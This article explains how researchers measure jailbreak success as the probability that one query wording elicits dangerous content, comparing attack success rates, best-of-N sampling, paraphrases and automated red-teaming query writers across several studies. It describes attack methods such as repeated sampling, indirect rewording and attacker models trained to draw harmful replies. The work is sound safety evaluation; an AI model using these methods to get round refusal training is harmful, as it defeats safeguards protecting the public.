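# Estimating Jailbreak Success as an Elicitation Probability: Methods, Results and Limits

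## What an elicitation probability is, and how it differs from an attack success rate

Companies train the large language models behind chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for instructions to make a toxic gas, and the training works most of the time. But a model's answer depends partly on chance, so someone who sends the same request a hundred times may get ninety-nine refusals and one set of instructions. The elicitation probability of a request with a specific wording is the chance that a single answer contains the dangerous content. Researchers estimate it by sending the same text many times and calculating the fraction of answers that contain that content.

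Small probabilities matter because a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen after release. A developer may test a model on thousands of examples before release, while the released model may process billions of queries a day. Anthropic's research summary *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* treats this gap as a major difficulty for testing.

### Why the same text brings different answers

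A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text, so one unlikely draw near the beginning can change the rest of the answer.

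A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a high temperature makes the probabilities more even and a low one favours the highest-scoring token. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Even then, small rounding differences in the graphics chips can change an answer.

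Refusal training changes these probabilities. Developers collect judgements about which of several answers is better and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. For a dangerous request, the preferred answer is a refusal. Training therefore makes harmful answers less likely, but nothing in the procedure sets their probability to exactly zero.

Some requests produce more varied answers than others. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful requests, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each temperature (a seed fixes the sequence of random draws). For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all fall in the same class of refusal, partial answer or full answer. On one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with mixed results rose from 5% at temperature 0 to 24% at temperature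 1. Copyright accounted for much of the instability. On the same Llama model, 89% of the requests that touched on copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Part of the 18 to 28% therefore comes from requests where it is unclear what the model should do.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for much rarer answers. They took 313 harmful requests from a public test set, left them undisguised, and drew 10,000 answers to each from five small open-weight models. With one greedy answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Phi-4 went from 1% to 27%. These figures are weak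 evidence about the much larger models that companies now serve, but they show that a test with one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully.

Nobody in that experiment used a jailbreak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful request's wording, or of the system's configuration, to get the system to comply. When a jailbreak works by rewording, the attacker keeps the goal (the underlying request) and replaces the query (the text actually sent) with one that has a higher elicitation probability.

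### The definition and its four ingredients

The formal definition comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Call the query x and an answer o, and let B(o) equal 1 if the answer shows the behaviour in question and 0 if it does not. Then

p(x) = E[B(o)], with o drawn at random from the target model's answers to x.

E is the expected value, the average over infinitely many draws. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the share of ones, so p(x) is the long-run share of answers that show the behaviour. If 3 of 200 sampled answers show it, the estimate is 1.5%. Angell and colleagues call the same quantity "query-risk".

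Four things go into the number, and a change in any of them can change it.

- The query, word for word. Two wordings of the same goal are two queries, each with its own probability.
- The target model together with its settings. These include the temperature, the maximum length of an answer and the system prompt, which is the standing text that an operator places before the conversation.
- The behaviour looked for. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that studies seldom write this down, and they point out that precision alone is no help: "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'" would be a perfectly precise criterion of harm and a useless one.
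- The judge, meaning the rule, classifier, model or person that applies the criterion to each answer.

The symbol B combines the true criterion with the judge that stands in for it. Chouldechova and colleagues use a separate function for each. This is safer because judges make mistakes, and every published estimate measures what the judge accepted.

### From one try to many

An attacker can try more than once. Let p be the chance of success on one try. The try fails with probability 1 - p. If the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 - p) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

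1 - (1 - p)^N.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive this for both jailbreaks and mathematics problems, since the reasoning is the same whether success means a harmful answer or a correct proof. With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 98% after 392. For any small p, the chance is about 63% after 1/p tries, so a query that works on average once in a million tries has a 63% chance of working at least once in a million tries.

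The assumption that tries are independent holds when each one opens a new conversation with the same model and settings, but it fails if the provider notices the attempts and closes the account.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the older and more common statistic. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ASR@1 for the expected share of goals that an attacker achieves with one attempt each, and ASR@N for the expected share achieved at least once within N attempts. Pass@k, a forerunner of ASR@N from code generation, is the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes its tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that estimating p from a limited sample and putting the estimate into the formula above gives a figure that is, on average, too low.

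Chouldechova and colleagues note that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, when the statistic is a share of goals. Making more attempts per goal raises it even if no single attempt is more likely to succeed. Their main example is a 2023 comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B, which reported rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the experimenters drew 392 answers per goal and counted the goal as achieved if the most promising one passed the judge. For the second, they drew one answer per goal. With 392 draws, any goal with a 1% chance of success per draw is almost sure to count as achieved, so we can't tell from the two figures which method is stronger.

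Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and achieved 83% of the goals. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts. The five-point difference means little because the studies used different judges, but much of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of attempts.

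### What an average hides

ASR@1 is the average success probability across goals. ASR@N depends on how those probabilities are spread, so two models with the same ASR@1 can have quite different success rates over N attempts.

ASR@1 can be identical for two models that differ greatly under repeated attempts. In a test with ten goals, each goal might have a 10% chance of success per try against the first model, while against the second, one goal succeeds every time and the other nine never do. ASR@1 is 10% for both. After 20 tries per goal, the first model's ASR is 1 - 0.9^20, or about 88%. The second model's ASR is 10% for any number of tries. Which model is more dangerous depends on what the goal that always succeeds is and how patient attackers are.

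The order of two average success rates can reverse as the number of tries grows. An appendix to *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with two sets of three programming problems. In the first set, the chances of success per try are 0.1%, 70% and 90%, an average of 53%. In the second, they are 5%, 10% and 25%, an average of 13%. Over twenty tries, the average chance of at least one success is higher for the second set, at 84% against 67%, because one problem in the first set is still almost never solved.

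Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal when they ran two attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini. The method with the lower ASR@1 had overtaken the other by the fifteenth attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues observed the mechanism in the Llama 2 chat models. As they raised the temperature, the average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the very highest settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers climbed. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one answer, but others went from a practically zero chance to a slightly higher one, which was enough to produce a success within 49 answers.

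The remedy is to measure each query's success rate separately and keep the whole distribution. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) did this for 384 generated attacks, repeating each one word for word 50 times. Most attacks had success rates near zero, and a smaller group succeeded often. The mean of such a distribution is the ordinary single-try ASR, but the distribution cannot be recovered from the ASR alone.

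### Two sources of randomness

The result of such a test depends on chance in two ways, through which query somebody writes and which answer is sampled from the model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two for ordinary tests of ability using the law of total variance. The total variance of the scores equals the variance between the questions' average scores (some questions are harder than others) plus the average variance between the scores of repeated answers to the same question.

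In the ten-goal example, a yes-or-no outcome with an average of 10% has a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 against either model. Against the first model, all ten goals have the same probability of success, so all of the variance comes from drawing the answers. Against the second, the outcome for each goal is certain in advance, so all of the variance comes from the choice of goal. A tester can tell these cases apart only by drawing more than one answer per goal.

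The distinction also matters to an attacker with a single goal. Suppose the goal can be worded in ten ways, one of which always works while the other nine never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it twenty times has a 10% chance of success. An attacker who picks again at random before each of the twenty tries has an 88% chance. Feng and colleagues assume the second kind of attacker, since each attempt in their model draws a new query, a new answer and a new verdict from the judge. Their success probability for a goal is therefore an average over wordings, whereas an elicitation probability is defined for one wording.

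The idea of measuring that probability grew out of work that handled the two sources differently. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a form of automated red teaming, which uses one model to search for another's failures. One language model wrote half a million test questions, the target model replied, and a classifier judged 3.7% of the replies offensive. That rate is an average over both questions and replies, so it doesn't show whether a few questions nearly always drew offensive replies or many did so occasionally.

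Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, removed the second source of randomness by running small models at temperature 0, so that each input had one fixed output. They then estimated how often a random input would produce a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their employer, the Alignment Research Center, explained in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* that such estimates matter in practice because a model may receive far more inputs in deployment than in training, and some behaviours would be unacceptable even once.

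In February 2025 Jones and colleagues again treated answers as random and studied the elicitation probability of each query, using many generated queries for each dangerous goal. They derived three further statistics from it. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one success when the model answers each of n queries once.

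| Statistic | Treatment of answers | Treatment of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability | Average over all possible answers | One fixed query |
| Wu and Hilton's probability | One fixed answer per input | Average over inputs |
| ASR@1 | One random answer | Average over goals, and over wordings if the attacker varies them |
| ASR@N | At least one success in N attempts | Average over goals; the attempts may repeat a query or vary it |
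| Worst-query risk | Average for each query | Maximum over n queries |
| Behaviour frequency | Average for each query | Share of queries above the threshold |
| Aggregate risk | One random answer per query | At least one success among n queries |

For the same model, some of these measures can be low while another is high. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 50% is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

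## The direct measurement: many generated queries, many answers to each

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk all depend on the elicitation probabilities of a large number of queries. The direct way to estimate those probabilities is to write the queries and sample many answers to each one. Jones and colleagues did this in one experiment, whose target model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. In most of their other experiments they used calculations that skip the sampling and take less compute, so this experiment tests whether those calculations resemble what an attacker would encounter.

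### From 19 questions to a million answers

The experiment starts with 19 short questions. The ten chemical questions cover toxic gases, explosives, an incendiary, chemical weapons and an illegal drug. The nine biological questions cover a toxin and several pathogens, including how to grow the pathogens or make them more dangerous. For each question, Jones and colleagues wrote a one-sentence answer and picked a keyword from it, usually a required ingredient or step.

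The researchers then used a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the queries, because an ordinary chatbot might refuse. Anthropic had fine-tuned this version to help with any request. For each query, the model received one of the questions and a meta-prompt with instructions to write a text that would lead another model to the answer without giving the answer away. It ran at temperature 1. The stricter of the two meta-prompts required the query to contain the original question word for word.

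Next, the researchers removed every query that contained the question's keyword, to imitate an attacker who does not yet know the answer. The filter also prevents a counting error. Models often repeat words from a query, even in a refusal, so an answer to a query containing the keyword could count as a "success" without adding any information. But the filter only checks for the keyword, so it would miss a query that describes the ingredient without naming it.

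For each combination of question and meta-prompt that passed a preliminary screen, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or a million answers in total. They estimated a query's elicitation probability as the share of its answers that contained the keyword, so the estimates move in steps of one percentage point. If fewer than ten queries had produced any answer with the keyword, the researchers sampled 500 answers per query instead, for a total of five million answers and steps of 0.2 points. They probably chose ten as the minimum because their forecasting method uses the ten highest probabilities.

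### The screening step

The screen used 100 queries for each combination, with ten answers to each. Jones and colleagues continued only if the highest estimated probability was below 0.5, meaning that no query had succeeded more than four times out of ten. They stopped otherwise because a developer who has already found a query that works half the time doesn't need a forecast to know that the model has a problem.

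The screen removed the combinations on which Claude 3.5 Haiku performed worst, so the reported results cannot show how easily the model disclosed chemical and biological information in general. Nineteen questions and two meta-prompts make 38 possible combinations, but the paper's text does not say how many passed the screen.

Ten answers are also too few to measure a probability well, and the screen depends on the highest of 100 such measurements. If every query in a combination has a true probability of 20%, a single query has only a 3% chance of succeeding at least five times out of ten, but the chance that at least one of 100 queries does so is 96%. The screen would almost certainly remove this combination, even though every query's true probability is well below 50%. If every query had a probability of 10%, the screen would remove the combination 15% of the time.

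The screen can also wrongly pass a combination with one very effective query among 100, because a query with a true probability of 50% has a 38% chance of succeeding four times or fewer. It therefore tends to remove combinations in which many queries work moderately well and keep those in which almost all queries fail but a few may work well.

### Three stand-ins for dangerous content

Dangerous answers are hard to define in a way that a computer can check millions of times, so Jones and colleagues used three substitutes. These differ in how much computation they need and how closely they match a real attack.

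The cheapest to interpret is the probability that the model answers with one fixed sentence, the one the researchers wrote for the question. A language model assigns a probability to each token given all the text before it, so the probability of a sentence with tokens t₁ to t_L after a query x is a product:

P(sentence | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(t_L | x, t₁, …, t_{L-1}).

One run of the model gives all of these factors, without sampling any answers. But the result counts only one wording. If a sentence has 12 tokens and each has a probability of 50%, the sentence has a probability of 0.02%. A model that revealed the information in every answer could still give this sentence a probability that low, because it would phrase the information in thousands of ways. The fixed-sentence probability is therefore a lower bound on the chance of a dangerous answer, and the real chance may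 be much higher.

The probability of the keyword alone is one factor in the same product, the chance that the keyword comes next given the query and the earlier words of the fixed sentence. It takes the same amount of computation and is usually much higher than the full product, partly because the earlier words already begin a cooperative answer. The calculation therefore skips the point at which the model would normally refuse. An attacker would get this probability only by writing the beginning of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling, which ordinary chat websites do not offer.

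Searching for the keyword anywhere in a sampled answer comes closest to what an attacker sees. It allows any wording and includes the chance of a refusal, but it takes far more compute. The model runs once for each new token, so sampling 100 answers of 200 tokens takes 20,000 single-token runs per query.

| Stand-in | Work for one query | What it leaves out | Where Jones and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|---|
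| Probability of one fixed sentence | One run of the model | All other wordings of the same information | Forecasts of worst-query risk and aggregate risk; choosing between two query writers |
| Probability of the keyword after the words before it | One run of the model | The chance of a refusal before that point | Forecasts of behaviour frequency |
| Keyword anywhere in a sampled answer | 100 or 500 complete answers | Whether the answer is correct or useful | The Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment |

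The behaviour-frequency forecasts had to use the keyword probability because they predict how many queries exceed thresholds between 10% and 90%, and the fixed sentences rarely had probabilities that high. The worst-query forecasts covered four target models. Two were base models, which have not been trained to refuse, so much of the evidence concerns how likely a model is to write a certain sentence rather than how often a jailbreak works.

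In its summary of the research, Anthropic mentions that the researchers sampled many answers "in some cases". The summary's main example of an accurate misuse forecast extrapolates from 900 queries to 90,000. It must use the calculated probabilities, since the sampling experiment had only 10,000 queries per combination. Angell and colleagues later described the whole method as using a handcrafted fixed sentence in place of the chance of harm. That description fits most of the forecasts but leaves out the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment.

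### What the keyword test counts

Jones and colleagues describe the sampled measure as the probability of "useful instructions" and call the experiment an extension to "correctness", but they measured only whether an answer contained one keyword. An answer can contain the keyword without being useful or correct. For example, a safety warning may name the same ingredient as a recipe, or an answer may mention the ingredient and get everything else wrong. Several keywords are common words with other meanings, and one is only a fragment of a chemical name, so they can appear for unrelated reasons.

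The test also misses some dangerous answers. Many substances can be made in more than one way, and an answer that describes a different method may never use the keyword. Even a correct answer that contains the keyword may give only one of the many facts someone would need. Jones and colleagues do not report how often the test agreed with a human reader, so the size of these errors is unknown.

Some of the questions are weak examples of dangerous knowledge. One is about the history of a well-known terrorist group, and others are about standard laboratory methods, such as detecting infected cells, which is useful for diagnosis. A model that answers these questions may be behaving as its developer intended, and the person asking could find the same information in a textbook or a news archive. A 30% elicitation probability for such a question is therefore much less concerning than 30% for a question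 about a nerve agent.

Comparing queries for the same question is safer than comparing different questions, because the keyword stays the same. But a query that invites a long, harmless discussion of a substance gives the keyword more chances to appear than a query that gets a one-line refusal. Some of the highest scores could therefore come from harmless mentions of the keyword, which matters because the forecasts depend entirely on those scores.

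### How the probabilities were spread

Many of the queries had probabilities too low to measure with a few hundred answers, and a small number had much higher ones. Jones and colleagues repeatedly divided the queries into a small set and a larger one and compared the highest probability in each. When the highest probability was below 50% in the small set and above 50% in the larger one, the two differed by 57 percentage points on average. In those cases, a developer who tested only the small set would have greatly underestimated how effective the most effective query was.

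To study the upper end of the distribution, the researchers ranked the queries and looked at the probability that only one query in n exceeds, for increasing n. They plotted a transformed version of this probability against n on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on this plot means that the logarithm of the probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor with each tenfold increase in n. For example, if one query in 100 has a probability of at least 1% and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10%, the logarithm has halved. If it halves again, one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least 32%.

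The upper ends of the plots were roughly straight in many settings but not all. Jones and colleagues call them "qualitatively linear", a judgement by eye, and note that both the choice of queries and the sampling of answers add noise to the measurements. The result still matters to their argument because a straight line lets them extend the pattern to more queries than they tested. If the line had appeared only in the calculated probabilities, there would be little reason to expect it in real attacks.

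The screening may have contributed to the shape. It tended to keep combinations in which most queries failed, so most of their probabilities were likely to be near zero. This doesn't explain why the upper ends are straight, but it means the overall shape may not hold for questions the model answers more readily.

The shape also depends on the query writer. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely a prompt was to cause extremely long or repetitive answers, using prompts generated by a random procedure based on another model's vocabulary. The estimates changed substantially when they used a different model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues treat their estimates as a property of the target model together with the distribution of prompts, and advise against reading such numbers as the rate at which a behaviour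 occurs in actual use. The same caution applies to 10,000 queries from a single helpful-only model.

Pernice and Aranguri write in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the straight line may reflect differences between queries more than variation among the answers to any one query. They consider research on many queries and research on many answers to one query complementary.

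### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues took the second approach. They sampled each of their five models at temperature 1, drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 undisguised requests, or more than three million answers per model.

The requests and the judge come from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The requests fall into six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods, with at least 50 in each. Souly and colleagues chose requests that the leading models of the time refused and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that researchers could publish the models' answers safely. A success on this set therefore shows that the model failed to refuse, but not that it revealed anything hard to find.

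The judge is a small language model that reads the whole answer and scores it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Souly and colleagues trained it on scores that reflect whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. Angell and colleagues counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. This is a better test than a keyword search because an answer has to address the request in some detail to count as harmful.

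| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer: 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the number of requests rose from one to about 56. A request counts towards the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B even if 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were refusals, so the figure roughly means that three quarters of the requests have elicitation probabilities of about one in 10,000 or more.

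Which of two models looked safer depended on the number of answers sampled per request. In a subset of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 17%. With 10,000 answers per request on the full set, Llama had the higher share. Angell and colleagues report that the order switched at about 1,000 answers per request. The larger sample is more relevant if attackers can make thousands of attempts at the same request, while the smaller one is closer to the experience of someone who asks a few times and gives up.

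The number of answers a tester needs depends on the purpose of the test. Larsen wanted to know how a model usually responds to a request. For Llama 3.1 8B, ten answers across different temperatures were enough to match the majority verdict more than 97% of the time. But ten answers would almost never reveal a harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000.

The single answer in the table is greedy, while the 10,000 answers are sampled at temperature 1, so some of the increase could be due to temperature rather than the number of answers. Other experiments suggest that temperature has a small effect on the average rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 6.8% at temperature 0.7 and 7.6% at temperature 1, using repeated answers to identical prompts. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance at temperature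 1, possibly because the answers became less coherent. But Chouldechova and colleagues showed with Llama 2 that a higher temperature can increase the share of requests with at least one success even when the average barely changes.

Errors by the judge are a more serious concern. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a request that never produced a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of appearing in the right-hand column. Souly and colleagues compared the judge with human ratings and found good agreement, but their 1,361 rated answers were too few to detect an error rate of one in 10,000.

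The results put some limit on this problem. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, a rate of one in 50,000 answers would produce Olmo's entire 17.9%, so the rate for Olmo's answers cannot have been much higher. The same rate would account for about 18% of the requests for any model, far below the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. But the judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others. Someone would have to read the answers it marked as harmful to find out, which would not take long for requests with only one or two such answers out of 10,000.

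Angell and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering or conversations with more than one turn. Pernice and Aranguri sampled even more answers, 100,000 for each of 200 harmful requests, from another small model, Qwen 3 4B. Both groups used their samples to test faster ways of estimating rare probabilities. Angell and colleagues used their 10,000 answers as the reference for a method called importance sampling.

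A tester who can sample a million answers has to decide how to divide them among queries. The Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment used 10,000 queries with 100 answers each, which can reveal unusually effective wordings but will usually show no successes for a query that works once in 10,000 tries. Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 100 queries can detect probabilities that low, but only for those 100 wordings.

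## How the instructions for writing queries change the probability

In the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment, one model wrote all 10,000 queries for each combination of question and meta-prompt. With different instructions, the same model would have written different queries, some of which would have worked better or worse. Several experiments show how much the results depend on who writes the queries and with what goal.

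### The two meta-prompts

Jones and colleagues used two meta-prompts. Both instruct the query writer to produce a specific, detailed text that leads a model to answer the question, without stating the answer or hinting at it. The first lets the query approach the topic indirectly. The query may mention the question and should describe a situation in which the answer could come up naturally, with enough background to guide the target model towards it. The second requires the query to contain the question word for word, forbids information that would help to produce the answer, and sets a length of 40 to 60 words.

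Jones and colleagues write that they included the second meta-prompt because it makes jailbreaking harder. This is plausible, since refusal training prepares a model for plainly worded dangerous questions. But they give no average elicitation probability for either meta-prompt and average their forecast errors over both, so the size of the difference is unknown. Even separate averages would not show what causes the difference, because the ban on helpful information and the length limit could matter as much as the verbatim question.

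The screening step would distort the comparison further. If the first meta-prompt is more effective, the screen removed more of its combinations, so the remaining averages could look similar even if the meta-prompts differed greatly. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both.

A success probably also means something different under each meta-prompt. This is an inference, because Jones and colleagues did not compare the successful answers. An indirect query may draw out the keyword in a harmless context, which the keyword test would still count as a success. If the query contains the dangerous question itself, an answer with the keyword is more likely to be a reply to that question. The easier meta-prompt can therefore give a higher estimate than the harder one while making each success less clearly a jailbreak.

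Some invented figures show how misleading this could be. Suppose 30% of the answers to indirect queries contain the keyword, and a third of those give real instructions. Suppose also that 8% of the answers to verbatim queries contain it, and 90% of those give real instructions. The keyword test would show a nearly fourfold difference between the meta-prompts, but the rates of real instructions would be 10% for indirect queries and 7.2% for verbatim ones.

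An experiment with a stricter judge somewhat supports this inference. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models in the original English and four other versions: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical question. A judge model decided separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it gave harmful content of practical use.

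| Model | Refusals, original wording | Refusals, indirect wording | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% | 85.4% | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 87.6% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 70.5% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 61.6% | 14.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% | 85.7% | 18.9% | 6.8% |

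With the indirect wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often, but it also gave half as many harmful answers. The share of answers that were neither refusals nor harmful rose from about 14% to about 31%. A keyword search could easily count some of these answers as successful jailbreaks. The evidence is limited because only the two Gemini models show the pattern clearly, and DeepSeek-V3 refused the indirect questions more often. Zhou and colleagues also stopped every answer at 256 tokens, so some may have ended before they reached anything harmful.

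Indirect queries are worth testing, especially where the attacker lacks only a single fact, because an attacker doesn't care whether an ingredient appears in a recipe or a history lesson. But for most of the 19 questions, a passing mention of one fact would help an attacker little. The second meta-prompt is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether refusal training works against a plain request. The first is better for finding out whether a model reveals the information when asked indirectly, provided that the judge reads the whole answer.

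### Paraphrases without any attack

The wording of a query can change the elicitation probability a great deal, even if nobody is trying to defeat the model's training. Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to paraphrase each of their 313 test requests 25 times. Grok-3 refused four requests related to biological hazards, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. The researchers then estimated the elicitation probability of every paraphrase for several small models, using importance sampling to reduce the number of answers they needed.

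Many paraphrases raised or lowered the probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading hostility towards foreigners, the probability on Llama 3.1 8B was about one in ten million in the original wording and 28% in the most effective paraphrase. On Phi-4 it rose from about one in a million to 19%, and on Qwen2.5 7B from one in 5,000 to 45%. The same paraphrase was most effective on Phi-4 and Qwen, but a different one was most effective on Llama.

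The 28% is the highest of 25 noisy estimates, so it is more likely than the others to be too high. Angell and colleagues checked for this by drawing ordinary samples from the paraphrases with the highest estimates. In their subset of 100 requests with 100 answers each, the most effective paraphrases raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 11% to 61% on Llama, from 17% to 64% on Qwen and from 5% to 31% on Phi-4.

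The very low estimates are harder to check because a request that succeeds once in ten million tries will almost certainly produce no success in even 10,000 ordinary samples. The exact size of the increase for the request about foreigners is therefore uncertain, although the increase is very large.

Some of the published paraphrases are also milder than the original requests, although Angell and colleagues describe the paraphrases as generally equivalent. In one original request, the user wants to beat up a neighbour, while the paraphrase mentions only a physical confrontation. Another paraphrase, of a request for help with an undeserved refund, omits the user's admission that the plan is a trick. A model that helps more readily after such a change is partly responding to a less harmful request. Nobody has reported how many of the 7,725 paraphrases changed the meaning in this way.

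Zhou and colleagues checked whether their rewordings kept the original meaning, and found that wording affected individual requests much more than averages. They made 20 comparisons, each between one reworded version and the original on one model. Only the Chinese translation on GPT-4o-mini showed a statistically significant increase in harmful answers, from 7.6% to 13.5%. Yet between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one other version. The averages stayed fairly steady because other requests went from harmful answers to safe ones.

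Five versions of a request give a model more chances to fail than one, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the result. They sent the original wording five times to two of the models at temperature 0. The text of the answers often changed, but none went from safe to harmful. The result also changed little when they left out rewordings that had changed the intent. Wording affected harmless requests too. Between 6% and 18% of a set of 250 got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one other version.

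At temperature 0, this experiment could detect only large changes. A request whose jailbreak probability rises from one in ten million to one in a thousand would almost certainly look safe in both wordings. The 5% to 13% figure therefore leaves out most changes among rare answers, the ones that matter to someone who can try thousands of times.

### Why the result belongs to a set of queries

A single query's elicitation probability is the same whoever wrote the query, but the average over many queries, worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk all depend on which queries are in the set.

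Suppose two query writers contribute to a test. The queries from the first succeed 20% of the time on average, and those from the second 0.1% of the time. If a share w of the queries comes from the first writer, the overall average is

w × 20% + (1 - w) × 0.1%.

If the first writer produces w = 1% of the queries, the average is 0.2% + 0.099%, or about 0.3%, and that writer accounts for two thirds of the successes. With the same target model, raising the writer's share to 10% raises the average to about 2.1%, and removing the writer lowers it to 0.1%.

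A small test can also miss the more effective writer. A tester who draws 100 queries at random from the 1% mixture has a 37% chance of getting none from that writer. The estimated average would then be about 0.1%, and the estimated worst-query risk could be far too low. Sampling more answers to the same 100 queries would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

Chouldechova and colleagues make the dependence explicit by defining a success rate in terms of a threat model, which consists of the criteria for success, a probability distribution over goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. They compare a measured success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial. Just as a trial needs to specify the wider group of patients its results are meant to describe, a jailbreak test needs to specify the attackers. The query writer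 and the meta-prompt are part of the attack conditions in this framework, so two tests with different meta-prompts estimate different quantities, even if the target, the goals and the judge are the same.

In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared several ways of generating questions that might draw offensive replies from a chatbot. Their simplest method used only a short general instruction and produced the half-million questions with a 3.7% success rate. In a second method, they also showed the query writer five of these questions as examples, usually ones that had worked, and in a third they trained the writer on the successful questions. Both methods increased the success rate, though training also made the questions less varied.

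The fourth method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the query writer for questions that drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues added a penalty for straying too far from the query writer's original behaviour, because without it the writer might have repeated a single successful question. With the weakest penalty they tried, the success rate exceeded 40%, more than ten times the rate of the simplest method. But 78% of the questions contained the same word. The 40% therefore mainly describes how the chatbot responded to one kind of question, and thousands more questions from the same writer would have revealed little about the chatbot's other weaknesses.

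With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as a set written by paid human testers. But the people and the models used different approaches: about 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the simplest method. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of testing complement each other. They noted that a test without failures is evidence of low risk only for the distribution of queries tested.

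### Stronger and weaker query writers

A tester with a fixed budget may have to choose between fewer queries from an expensive model and more from a cheap one. Jones and colleagues studied this choice with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger query writer and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the weaker one. The aim was to find the query most likely to produce a fixed harmful sentence. They assumed that a Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query. At a price ratio of 10, for example, the tester could buy 50,000 Haiku queries or 5,000 Sonnet queries.

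For each choice, the researchers took between 100 and 1,000 queries from each writer and forecast which writer would do better with the full budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the writer that won more often. When the actual highest probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

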